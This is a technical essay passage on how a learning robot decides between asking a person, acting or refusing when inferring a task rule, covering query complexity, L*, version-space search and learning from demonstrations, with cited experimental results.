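c < N × min((1 − p)L, pg).

With N = 100 and the earlier costs, the robot should ask for any p between 0.002 and 0.9999. At p = 0.9, even a question that cost 400 would be worth asking. A new robot should therefore ask first about the orderings it will encounter every day.

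This calculation assumes that nobody notices the mistakes. If the first wet recharge visibly damaged the charger, the loss would occur once instead of a hundred times. The label may also go out of date, for example if somebody installs a waterproof charger. On the other hand, the formula leaves out what an answer reveals about other orderings. If three states are enough, for example, a no to *wr* also determines the verdict on *wdwdr*.

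### Where the probability comes from

The person can dispute L, g and c with the robot, but the robot has to work out p itself. The same five labels are consistent with very different values of p.

| How the robot weighs the rules | p for *wr* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,751 rules are equally probable | 0.72 | ask |
| The eight two-state machines share 50% of the probability | 0.86 | ask |
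| They share 64% | 0.90 | ask |
| They share more than about 96% | above 0.99 | act |
| Only the smallest machines count | 1 | act |

The preference for small machines again favours the permissive verdict. In the last row, (1 − p)L is zero for every L, so no penalty for a wet recharge would make the robot ask. Many learners are in this position by default, because they return one smallest machine and treat it as the task.

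A preference for strict rules can also stop the robot from asking. The table-setting robot of Shah and colleagues gave more weight to formulas with more requirements each time a demonstration satisfied them. We can apply their calculation to two candidate rules, "recharge" and "recharge, and be dry when you do". Starting from even odds, the two acceptable runs favour the strict rule by a factor of four. The three unacceptable labels favour the loose rule by a factor of 1.5 each, so p is 0.46 and the robot asks. After two more good demonstrations, p would be 0.17, and the robot would refuse *wr* without asking. A person who didn't mind wet recharging would then get a slower robot and never learn why. This does less harm than a wet recharge, since each refusal loses at most g.

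Classification researchers noticed this weakness long ago. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal if the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites the same line of work as showing that the rule performs poorly when the errors are large, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. With separate thresholds, the robot could keep 0.2 as the point below which it refuses, but never perform an unlabelled ordering without a person's approval if the damage would be permanent.

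Asking the agent how confident it is may not help. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. One reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 on every failed grasp. Another reported 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When the cost of a question changed, none of the six adjusted how often it asked as the rule required. The failure isn't universal, since Dong and colleagues got good results from probabilities stated by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pathak and Krishna didn't test the strongest models available.

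Pathak and Krishna's remedy is to measure how often the agent is right. Our robot could count how often the person accepts an ordering that its minimal machine accepts and its conservative machine rejects. The person would accept 74% of the 23 short disagreements with the most permissive minimal machine, which is well inside the range for asking. But that average combines harmless orderings with the six in which the robot recharges only while wet. Pathak and Krishna avoid this by measuring accuracy separately for each type of failure, which the robot can't do until it knows that being wet matters.

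This problem is less serious than it looks because the range for asking is wide. The robot can calculate p under several weightings and ask if any of the results falls between 0.2 and 0.99. As the two-state machines' combined share of the probability goes from 0 to 95%, p for *wr* goes from 0.72 to just under 0.99, so the robot asks in every case.

### Worst cases and minimum regret

An agent doesn't need p if it compares only the worst outcome of each choice. For *wr*, the worst outcomes are a loss of 100 from acting, 5 from refusing and 1 from asking, so the robot asks. As long as at least one candidate rejects *wr*, a preference for small automata doesn't change this decision.

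The drawback is that the robot behaves the same way at p = 0.9 and at p = 0.9999. It asks about any disputed ordering for which L and g are both greater than c, however implausible the objection. If every three-state machine is a candidate, it could ask about each of the 35 unlabelled short traces. An absurd candidate can add a question, and the robot can miss a question that mattered if a candidate is removed.

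In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, Shah and colleagues use "minimum regret" for a rule based on an average, not the worst case. It scores a run by the total probability of the formulas the run satisfies minus that of the rest. They compared this rule with following the single most likely formula, and with a "chance-constrained" version that keeps only the most likely formulas until their total probability reaches a chosen level. The task was to place eight objects on a dinner table. The robot had 25 candidate formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely.

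| Planning rule | Formulas used | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orderings produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, 90% level | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, 70% level | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely formula | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering requirements, so a robot that followed only that formula broke the true rule in half its runs. Relying on it is the same mistake as relying on one minimal machine about *wr*. Adding two more formulas removed nearly all the violations, even though none of the three was the true formula.

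Minimizing regret leads our robot to choose *wdr*, which every candidate accepts. The robot stays safe without asking anyone, but it takes three extra steps on every trip and never learns whether they were necessary.

The more serious objection is that this average does not include losses. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a formula with a probability of 80% requires the agent to visit a certain place, and two other formulas, with a combined probability of 20%, forbid it. The minimum-regret planner always goes there. If the visit had the losses assumed for *wr*, the expected loss would be 20 for going and 4 for staying away.

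The worst-case rule seems better for mistakes that nobody can repair, because the robot's estimate of p is least reliable for orderings unlike its examples. For muddy floors and extra mats, the rule would waste the person's time, and a rough estimate of p is good enough.

### Trying it instead of asking

Many learners of reward machines answer questions about an ordering by trying it. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that uses membership queries to check whether a sequence of events would earn a particular sequence of rewards. The learner trains itself to produce the sequence by giving itself a reward of 1 each time it produces the next event, and it compares the rewards it receives from the task with those in the query. If it has no answer after 500 episodes, it records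 a "no", which it corrects if the sequence turns up later. In a simulated office, it found the best behaviour for three tasks after roughly 0.2, 1.8 and 4 million training steps.

To find out by acting, our robot would have to drive through the water, plug itself in and see what reward it got. This works only if the reward reflects the true rule. If the reward came from a battery sensor, recharging while wet would look like a success, and the corrosion would appear months later. In a simulator, somebody has already written the true rule into the reward. Nobody has done that for the robot's charger, so the robot asks a person.

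The result of a single try also has to be typical. Xu and colleagues assume that the same behaviour always earns the same reward. Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*. In their example, a coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time, so an agent that makes the right delivery sometimes earns nothing. If a wet recharge caused a short circuit 10% of the time, the robot would have a 59% chance of getting through five tries without one, and might conclude that *wr* was fine.

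Even if one try did settle the matter, it would cost (1 − p)L, or 10 in the example, compared with 1 for a question. Repeating the task doesn't change this comparison, because the robot can use what it learns from either a try or an answer on all N occasions. But repetition does make trying better than refusing. Over 100 occasions, refusing costs 450 in expectation, so if nobody will ever answer and the damage is repairable, the robot should try *wr* once. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this kind of learning by comparing the value of asking first, minus the cost of the question and the answer, with the value of acting and learning from the user's correction.

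When a mistake is permanent, an agent learns from it too late. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing shows in advance which is which, so no agent can learn safely by trying them. They prove that an agent can do nearly as well as a human mentor if it asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and that the share of steps on which it asks eventually falls to zero.

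The guarantee requires a way to measure how similar two situations are, and it weakens as situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, the exponent is about 0.95, so the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks very slowly.

The table-setting robot carried out a doubtful run and then asked a person about it. It didn't need a truthful reward from its environment, because the person supplied the verdict. But it had already taken the physical risk by the time it asked. With L = 100 and p = 0.5, the expected loss from that run is 50. The robot could instead ask about *wr* by describing the ordering in words, or by driving up to the charger while wet and stopping before plugging in.

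### When nobody answers

If the robot gets no answer about *wr*, it must either act or refuse, and at p = 0.9 it should refuse. Refusing loses little as long as the robot can produce an ordering that every candidate accepts, such as any trace the person has labelled acceptable. The robot detours over the drying mat, produces *wdr* and loses three steps. Shah and colleagues' table-setting robot had a similar default. When nobody was available to give a verdict, it planned by minimum regret on its current belief.

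The choice is harder if somebody has removed the mat and blocked the dry route. Refusing now means a flat battery, so suppose g rises to 60. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 54 for refusing and 10 for acting, so the robot should recharge while wet. It should still act at p = 0.72, but it should refuse at p = 0.46, the value from the calculation that favours strict rules. When the robot could ask, all three values led to the same decision. Without an answer, the decision depends on whether p is above 0.625, so a mistaken preference for small or strict rules can do real damage. The robot should ask about such orderings while it still has some charge.

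The robot can also wait for the person to become available. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who is available in each period with probability a, and assigns separate costs to notifying the person, getthe answer and each period of delay. Suppose each period is one minute and each minute of waiting costs the robot 0.5. The average wait is 1/a minutes, so asking and waiting costs 1 + 0.5/a. This is less than the 4.5 for refusing if the average wait is under seven minutes.

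The model assumes that a person's availability in one minute doesn't depend on the minute before, so if the robot is right to start waiting, it is right to keep waiting indefinitely. In practice, someone who hasn't replied for an hour probably won't reply soon, so a real robot needs a deadline.

Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person may answer while it works. Our robot could send its question as it sets off and treat the junction beyond the water as the deadline for a reply. If it found the short route blocked, it could withdraw the question, and the person would have lost only the time it takes to notice a message.

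Several robots that share one person can't treat c as fixed, because each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and in 864 simulated cases it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

Whatever the robot does while it waits, it shouldn't treat the lack of a reply as an answer. If it added *wr* to the sample as unacceptable because nobody had replied, it would eliminate every machine that accepts *wr* and have no disagreement left to ask about when the person came back.

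## How many questions are needed, and when can the agent stop?

If the robot can assume that the person's rule needs at most three states, nine answers determine the rule exactly, and two may be enough to choose a route. Without an assumption like this, no number of answers about single orderings can prove that the robot has the right rule. It must then either find someone who can check a whole machine or accept some chance of being wrong.

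### The fewest questions that could be enough

Each answer is yes or no, so q answers can form at most 2^q different patterns. The agent can't distinguish candidates that predict the same pattern, so it needs at least log₂ N questions in the worst case to separate N candidates.

*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a similar bound for a game in which one player thinks of a number and answers guesses with "too high" or "too low". For a number between 1 and 100, no strategy guarantees a win in fewer than seven guesses, though a lucky guess can win on the first try. The proof uses an opponent who always gives the answer that leaves more numbers possible, instead of committing to a number at the start.

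We can work out N for the robot by hand. Suppose the person has just rejected *wr*, recharging straight after getting wet, and consider machines with three states. The start state rejects, and *r* leads from it to an accepting state. Getting wet can't leave the machine in the start state, because *r* would then lead to acceptance and the machine would accept *wr*. It can't lead to the accepting state either, because the person rejected *w*. So *w* leads to a third state, "wet", which rejects. The labels restrict the other transitions as follows:

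| Transition | Possible targets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| from "wet" on *d* | start | the machine must reject *wd* and accept *wdr*, and *r* leads to acceptance from the start but not from "wet" |
| from "wet" on *r* | start or "wet" | the machine must reject *wr* |
| from "wet" on *w* | any of the three | no label |
| from the start on *d* | any of the three | no label |
| from the accepting state on *w*, *d* and *r* | any of the three for each | no label |

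Multiplying the options gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3³ = 486 machines, each representing a different rule. If the person had already accepted *rw*, *rd* and *rr*, the last three transitions would have to stay in the accepting state, because there is only one accepting state. That would divide the total by 27, leaving 18 machines.

Since log₂ 486 is about 8.9 and log₂ 18 is about 4.2, the robot needs at least nine more questions in the worst case for the 486 machines and at least five for the 18. It can get close to these limits by finding where each open transition leads. To find where *d* leads from the start, for example, it asks about *d*. If the answer is yes, *d* leads to the accepting state. If the answer is no, the robot asks about *dr*, which is acceptable if *d* led back to the start and unacceptable if it led to "wet". A transition with three possible targets takes at most two questions,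 and the one with two targets takes one, about *wrr*. Eleven questions are therefore always enough for the 486 machines, and five for the 18.

This person would have to answer only nine questions, because a single yes settles each of *rw*, *rd* and *rr*. The other six are *wr*, which comes first, and *wrr*, *ww*, *wwr*, *d* and *dr*.

### When each answer eliminates only one rule

These numbers are low because most answers eliminate many rules at once. The answer to *wr* alone reduces the 1,751 rules with at most three states to 486. In the worst case that Angluin describes, no question is nearly as useful.

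Suppose a task has two kinds of event and the person accepts exactly one sequence of 20 events. A DFA for this rule has 22 states, with 21 in a chain that follows the sequence and one dead state for everything else. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such rules, so the logarithmic bound is only 20 questions. But a question about one sequence reveals only whether that sequence is the accepted one. Each "no" eliminates a single rule, so an unlucky agent needs 1,048,575 questions, which would take the person 364 eight-hour days to answer at ten seconds each.

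Angluin proves the same lower bound of N − 1 for any N rules where the set of traces accepted by both rules in a pair is the same for every pair. A mirror-image result covers rules that each forbid one sequence and allow everything else. An agent looking for one forbidden sequence of 20 events might need more than a million "yes" answers before it identified the sequence. This case is more worrying for safety, because a long run of yeses would look like good evidence that no sequence was forbidden.

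The robot is better off because its rule depends on a condition, being wet, that many orderings share. An arbitrary exception to the rule would be much harder to find.

### Asking whether the whole machine is right

Equivalence queries can avoid the million questions. The agent proposes a machine that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the secret sequence.

Angluin describes a general strategy of this kind, called majority vote. The agent proposes a rule that classifies each trace the way most of the remaining candidates do. If the rule is wrong, the teacher returns a trace that it misclassifies, which eliminates at least half of the candidates. The agent therefore needs at most log₂ N proposals. Halving with membership queries works this well only if some trace splits the candidates evenly, and no trace does for the secret sequence. But majority vote is impractical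 for most tasks because the agent would have to list every remaining candidate.

L\*, which Angluin published in 1987, combines both kinds of query without such a list. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, present a version that keeps one trace for each state it has found and a set of endings that tell those states apart. It works as follows:

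1. Extend the trace for each known state by each event, and ask about the result followed by each ending.
2. If an extended trace behaves differently from every known state, add it as a new state and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, build a machine from the known states and propose it.
4. If the teacher gives a counterexample, use a binary search along it to find a new state and a new ending, and return to step 1.

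For the robot, L\* begins with the start state and the empty ending. It finds that *r* leads to a new state and asks about *rw*, *rd* and *rr*, which the person accepts. It then proposes a two-state machine that accepts once *r* has occurred. This is the permissive machine that wrongly accepts *wr*, and L\* can correct it only if the person notices the mistake. If they reply with *wr*, L\* adds the state "wet" and the ending *r*, asks seven more questions and proposes the right machine. By then it has made two proposals and asked 11 questions that weren't covered by the original five labels.

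For a rule with m states, the notes give a limit of m proposals and about m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log₂ n membership queries, where |Σ| is the number of events and n is the length of the longest counterexample. If no counterexample has more than 32 events, learning the secret-sequence rule takes at most 22 proposals and 1,562 membership queries.

An ordinary user can't reliably do the teacher's job. They would have to check how the two-state machine classifies infinitely many orderings before approving it, and they would have to think of *wr* to correct it. If they had thought of *wr*, they would probably have mentioned it already.

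Angluin showed that the secret-sequence lower bound still holds when the person can say "no" without giving an example, and Wissmann has a computer-checked proof that no algorithm can then learn every DFA with a number of queries polynomial in the DFA's size. If the agent proposes a machine that rejects everything, it learns from a plain "no" only that some sequence is acceptable.

### How much depends on the size limit

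Membership queries alone can't establish the rule, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of answers (lecture notes, University of Warsaw). With a limit on the number of states, the agent can finish, but the number of questions it needs depends heavily on that limit.

Suppose the robot allows for a fourth state after getting its nine answers. Under one rule that fits all nine, getting wet after two recharges cancels the task. The robot has to ask about *rrw* to exclude that rule.

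Software testers use the W-method, a standard way to list traces that expose any such difference. For the person's three-state rule and a limit of four states, the list has 52 traces. The person labelled five of those at the outset, which leaves 47 questions, including the nine. Choosing the traces more cleverly might reduce the number of questions, but with three events the list roughly triples for each state added to the limit.

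The robot therefore faces a trade-off that it can't settle from its examples. A limit of two states excludes the person's rule, and a limit of five makes the W-method's list longer than most people would tolerate.

### Checking every rival

Roy and Huang tested a learner that compares its hypothesis with one rival formula at a time. It needs a limit on formula size but no equivalence queries. The learner generates every temporal-logic formula up to the limit, keeps those that fit the labels (the version space), and takes a smallest one as its first hypothesis. If an answer contradicts the hypothesis, the learner adopts the rival instead. It stops when no formula left in the version space differs from the hypothesis.

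If the search for disagreements is complete, the person's rule is within the limit, and all the answers are correct, the learner ends with that rule or an equivalent formula. After the initial sample, it asks at most N − 1 questions, where N is the number of different rules in the class. Both results hold because a correct answer never eliminates the person's rule, and every answer eliminates either the hypothesis or its rival, along with any equivalent formulas. When the learner stops, all the remaining formulas are equivalent to the hypothesis, and the person's rule is one of them.

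This is no better than Angluin's worst case, but the learner did far better in experiments. Roy and Huang tested it on 36 target formulas. For 20 of these, the questions could use any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments: an office, a taxi, and two grids in which the agent needs a key to open a door. A program answered the learner's questions by evaluating the target formula, so the answers were always correct. The learner started each run with ten labelled traces. Each target had five runs, for a total of 100 runs with unrestricted questions and 80 in the simulated environments.

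The learner identified the target in all 180 runs when it compared its hypothesis with every rival. It needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the initial ten on free traces, and 2.5 in the environments, when it took the smallest rivals first. A second version stopped searching as soon as the three highest-ranked rivals yielded no questions.

| Order of rivals | Free runs solved with three rivals | Environment runs solved with three rivals | Average questions with three rivals (free / environment) | Average questions with all rivals (free / environment) |
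|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest first | 92 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 15.5 / 8.7 | 16.2 / 12.5 |
| closest to the hypothesis first | 64 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 13.5 / 8.6 | 15.9 / 12.2 |
| farthest first | 100 of 100 | 41 of 80 | 16.1 / 9.5 | 16.1 / 12.5 |
| most even split first | 100 of 100 | 64 of 80 | 15.7 / 10.6 | 15.7 / 12.4 |

The question counts include the initial sample. In every failed run, the learner stopped because none of the three rivals it chose led to a question, although others would have. The office was especially difficult, and only 5 of its 35 runs succeeded when the learner chose the smallest rivals first.

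Checking every rival added at most four questions on average, because most of the extra work was computation. In the environments, the learner discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run without asking anything. An agent that finds nothing to ask after a few comparisons should therefore keep comparing before stopping.

The number of questions also grew slowly as the rules became more complex. For the largest targets, the learner generated nearly four million formulas and used 20.9 labels on average, with the number of labels ranging from 13 to 32. Twenty-one labels could distinguish about two million rules if each label halved the remaining candidates. Many of the formulas were equivalent, so the learner may not have done quite as well as perfect halving, but it still eliminated many formulas at a time.

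The main weakness is that Roy and Huang always set the size limit one step above the size of the target, which a real agent wouldn't know. In one run with a large target, raising the limit by one more step produced 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. They leave a study with human users and mistaken answers to future work, so the results don't show how many of these questions a person would answer patiently or correctly.

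### Hints

Roy and Huang also let the learner ask what was wrong with an ordering, since a yes or no answer doesn't include that. The learner first asks general questions, such as whether something required is missing or whether events happen in the wrong order. It then asks for details, such as which event is missing and when it is required. In their example, a delivery must follow each pickup before the next pickup. The learner needed 16 labels with the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup, and 20 without it.

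The learner can use a hint to rank the candidate formulas or to prune them. Ranking changes the order in which the learner compares them. With pruning, the learner searches only the formulas that fit the hint, and widens the search only if none of them fits the labels.

| Hint | Average questions, free | Average questions, environment | Free runs solved | Environment runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
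| none | 16.2 | 12.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| correct, general, for ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| correct, general, for pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| incorrect, general, for ranking | 15.7 | 12.6 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| incorrect, general, for pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

In all these runs, the learner compared every rival. Pruning with a correct hint saved about two questions, while an incorrect one caused many runs to fail. Incorrect detailed hints were even worse, and the learner solved 58 of 100 free runs with them. Ranking saved few questions, but when the learner looked at only three rivals, correct hints raised its successes in the environments from 40 to 64.

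A person can easily give an incorrect hint accidentally. Suppose they tell the robot never to recharge while wet. This sounds like their rule, but they would accept *wrdr*, in which the robot recharges while wet, then dries off and recharges again. If the robot allowed four states and used the hint for pruning, it would first consider only rules that reject *wrdr*. It would reach the person's actual rule only if their answers eliminated all of those rules. Given how little pruning saves, ranking seems the better choice unless the person is very sure of the hint.

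### Starting with only a few candidates

LTLTalk, the tool presented in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), needed only 2.4 questions on average. It learns commands for a robot in a simulated world of coloured blocks. The user types a command and demonstrates it once. The tool generates up to five formulas that fit the demonstration, favouring those whose terms match the words of the command, and then shows the user simulated behaviour on which the two best formulas disagree.

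One demonstration also gives the tool several unacceptable examples. The tool assumes that the user would have stopped sooner if a shorter demonstration had been enough, so it labels every unfinished beginning of the demonstration unacceptable. A demonstration of *wdr* would produce our robot's labels for ε, *w* and *wd*. The tool found the intended formula in 38 of 50 runs with this assumption and in 16 without it.

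| System | Information at the start | Candidates | Further questions (average) | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavran and colleagues | a command and one demonstration | 5 | 2.4 | 38 of 50 |
| Roy and Huang, free traces | ten labelled traces | 916,000 formulas generated on average | 6.2 | 100 of 100 |
| Roy and Huang, environments | ten labelled traces | 57,000 formulas generated on average | 2.5 | 80 of 80 |

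The tasks differ, so the table doesn't show that one method is better. LTLTalk can ask so few questions because it discards nearly all the candidates before it asks the first one. Much of this filtering relies on the words of the command, and without them LTLTalk found the right formula in only 9 of 50 runs. The questions mattered too, since its first choice was right in only 15 of 50.

Asking questions can't recover a rule that isn't among the five candidates. Two of the ten tasks needed formulas of size 5, and the limit was 4, so all ten runs on those tasks failed. The tool still asked an average of 3.0 questions on one task and 1.8 on the other, and the user couldn't have told from these counts that the runs had failed.

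Raising the limit to 5 fixed one of the two tasks. In the other, the user wanted one item from each of two places, in any order. The demonstration had to visit one place first, so the tool learned a formula that required that order. That smaller formula was too strict, whereas our robot's smallest machines are too permissive. A second demonstration led the tool to the right formula.

### Stopping after random tests

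An agent that can't check every rival can test its final hypothesis on random traces. Angluin suggested this as a practical substitute for equivalence queries when the teacher is a human expert. The agent draws P traces independently from some distribution and asks the person about each. If it finds no mistake, it can say with confidence 1 − δ that the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction

ln(1/δ) / P

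of traces from that distribution. To see why, suppose the true error rate is more than ε. The chance that all P tests miss it is at most (1 − ε)^P, which is at most e^(−εP). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

If a hypothesis passes all 60 tests, its error rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 2,996 tests. An agent that tests several hypotheses in turn needs more tests for each, because every round gives it another chance to accept a wrong one.

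Roy and Huang tried this on the hypotheses from the version that compared only three rivals. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed only 21. The wrong hypotheses that survived disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, which was too rare for the tests to find but still within the formula's guarantee.

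The same thing could happen to our robot. Suppose it has settled on the permissive two-state machine, which is wrong on six of the 40 traces with at most three events. If it drew tests uniformly at random from those 40, 19 tests would give it a 95% chance of finding a mistake. But if it tested runs produced by driving at random, and only one in 500 contained a relevant wet recharge, 60 tests would have an 89% chance of missing the problem.

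Once the robot starts work, it takes the shortest route its machine allows, which is *wr*, rather than driving at random. The mistake that was rare in testing therefore happens on every trip. Drawing the tests from the robot's planned runs would avoid this mismatch, and if the robot planned the same run every time, one question would be enough.

Even with a correct estimate of the error rate, the agent has to weigh errors by their losses. If a wet recharge has a loss of 100, as assumed earlier, a 5% chance of one means an expected loss of 5 per trip, which is as much as the robot would lose by refusing *wr* when it was acceptable. An error rate of 5% might be fine for muddy floors, but not for anything that could damage the charger.

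### Stopping before the rule is known

The robot doesn't need to know the whole rule to charge its battery. Suppose that every run ends at the first recharge. Of the 486 rules that remain after the person rejects *wr*, many differ only on orderings that can no longer occur. If we count those as the same rule, 94 are left. (This count and the next come from the table of transitions above.)

Under 90 of the 94 rules, something other than a recharge can complete the task, such as crossing a drying mat. If the person says at the start that only a recharge can complete it, four rules remain. They differ on whether *dr* and *wwr* are acceptable. Whether *dr* is acceptable can't change the robot's plan, because that route is longer than the one for *wdr*. The robot only needs to ask about *wwr*, which means getting wet a second time and then recharging, because that could be quicker than drying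 off. The person says no, and the robot takes the route over the mat. It has asked two questions, about *wr* and *wwr*.

guess_dfa_VL stops when it reaches a fixed budget. Here, such a budget could have ended the questions before the robot asked about *wwr* or continued them long afterwards. But the robot's reason for stopping depends on the current map and on its assumption that three states are enough. If somebody moved the charger so that *dr* became the shortest route, the robot would have to ask about *dr* before setting off.

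## Should the agent ask for a label, a demonstration or a comparison?

To settle one doubtful ordering, such as *wr* (recharging straight after getting wet), the agent should ask for a label, because the person only has to answer yes or no. A demonstration can't prove anything about *wr*, but a detour in it can alert the agent to a rule it hadn't thought to ask about. Comparisons take less effort to give than demonstrations, but if the person may prefer one acceptable run to another, comparing *wr* with *wdr* (drying off before recharging) can't show that *wr* is unacceptable.

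### What a label and a demonstration rule out

Suppose the robot is considering the 1,751 consistent rules with at most three states. If the person labels *wr* unacceptable, that label eliminates 1,265 of them. A demonstration of *wdr* would eliminate none, because all 1,751 already accept it. A demonstration of *dr* would eliminate 378, but it would not settle whether *wr* is acceptable.

The robot can learn more from *wdr* if it considers the route as well as the events. On the map used earlier, the route that produces *wr* takes four steps and the one that produces *wdr* takes seven. If the person knew about the shorter route and wanted to finish quickly, they must have thought *wr* was unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to every other ordering they could have completed in fewer than seven steps. If *wwr* is one of these, a single demonstration answers both questions the robot needed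 to ask before choosing a route.

But this reasoning can also go wrong. The person has also shown the robot *r*, and the dry route takes nine steps on this map. If they had demonstrated the dry route here, the robot would conclude that *wdr* was unacceptable, even though it is labeled acceptable. The person may just have preferred to keep the robot dry.

The robot should therefore treat a detour as evidence rather than as a label. Suppose that people who object to *wr* take the detour 90% of the time, and people who don't object take it 10% of the time. If the 1,751 rules start out equally probable, *wr* has a 72% chance of being acceptable. One detour lowers that chance to 22%, and a second lowers it to 3%. With the costs assumed earlier, the robot should ask if that chance is between 20% and 99%, so it would still ask after one detour but would refuse *wr* without asking after two.

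### Inferring labels from a detour

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, turns this reasoning into an algorithm. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues model the demonstrator as somebody who usually acts so as to complete the task, but not always. For a candidate machine φ, they define the surprise h(φ) as −ln P(demonstrations | φ), which is large if the demonstrations would be improbable under that task. The program then looks for a machine with a low value of

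U(φ) = size(φ) + θ h(φ),

where size(φ) is the length of the machine's description in binary code and θ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. A larger machine can therefore win if it makes the demonstrations much more probable.

If the robot never slips, the model gives every path that completes the task the same probability, and gives failures almost none. Suppose that 60 paths satisfy the rule "recharge" and only six satisfy the person's stricter rule. A path that satisfies both has a probability of about 1/60 under "recharge" (a surprise of 4.1) and 1/6 under the stricter rule (a surprise of 1.8). The stricter rule scores better overall if its description is less than 2.3 units longer. With three such demonstrations, this limit rises to 6.9 units.

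There are infinitely many machines, so the program searches by guessing labels:

1. Pick a small machine that fits the labels guessed so far, of which there are none at first.
2. Find a point in the demonstration where changing the value of the alternatives would do most to reduce the surprise.
3. Generate a path that leaves the demonstration at that point, and give it the opposite of the machine's verdict.
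4. Add this guess to the labels and repeat, usually keeping changes that lower U and periodically going back to one of the best candidates so far.

In the original grid world, the demonstrator slips into the water and then visits the drying tile. If the current machine requires only recharging and avoiding lava, this detour is unexpected, so the program labels the direct path from the water to the charger unacceptable. For our robot, this would be a "no" to *wr*, which no two-state machine can fit.

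Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, the learner started with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava, plus one unfinished demonstration, and found a probable machine in fewer than six rounds. In the second, it had to learn the whole task from two complete demonstrations. It learned the drying rule in both tests, and in the second it also learned that touching lava means permanent failure. It found more probable machines than either a search through machines in order of size or a version of DISS that chose the points in step 2 at random.

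The learned machines were still partly wrong about what happens after a recharge. With the grid's layout and a planning limit of 15 steps, the first recharge effectively ended the run, so different rules about later events led to the same behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two tasks produce nearly the same behaviour in a workspace, a learner can't tell them apart there without strong prior assumptions or other information. For example, it can't learn to avoid lava in a workspace that has none.

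Our robot would have this problem if a drying mat lay across every route from the water to the charger. Anyone who got wet during a demonstration would then produce *wdr*, whatever they thought of *wr*. A label avoids this problem because the person can judge *wr* even though it can't happen in that building.

However, the robot can notice a detour without knowing what to ask, even if all its candidate machines accept *wr*. It could then ask, "Why didn't you go straight to the charger?" or ask for a label on *wr*. This seems safer than adding the guessed label to the sample, because the robot could no longer tell it apart from something the person had said.

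### Requesting a demonstration from a chosen point

If the robot waits for demonstrations, the person may take the dry route every time. The robot can instead choose where the demonstration begins. In most earlier methods, the learner requested the expert's action in one state at a time. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered requests for longer stretches of behaviour. In a later paper, Bajgar and colleagues point out that a person may find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label unrelated snapshots.

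Their learner picks the starting state from which it expects a demonstration to be most informative. One version measures information about the rewards, and the other, PAC-EIG, measures information about the learner's mistakes. PAC-EIG covers whether the learner's planned action in each state is correct, approximately correct or incorrect compared with each alternative. Once the better action is known, the learner has no reason to keep asking about the exact rewards.

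These methods choose only a position. Our robot also has to choose a history, because the right move from the same position depends on whether the robot is wet. In our extension of these methods, the robot drives through the water to the junction, where the charger is straight ahead and the mat is to one side, and then hands over control. If the person turns towards the mat, they have taken a detour exactly where the two machines disagree. If they drive onto the charger, *wr* is probably acceptable. The person never has to do anything they think is dangerous.

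In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner chooses the entire ordering. It uses L\* to select a sequence of subgoals, the demonstrator tries to carry it out, and the environment reports whether the task is complete. If it is, the demonstrator gives several more demonstrations of the same sequence. The hardest task was to visit five regions in a fixed order, with one region appearing twice. In new simulated environments, the learner completed this task 96% of the time, compared with 11% for a learner that remembered only which regions it had visited and 0.3% for one without memory.

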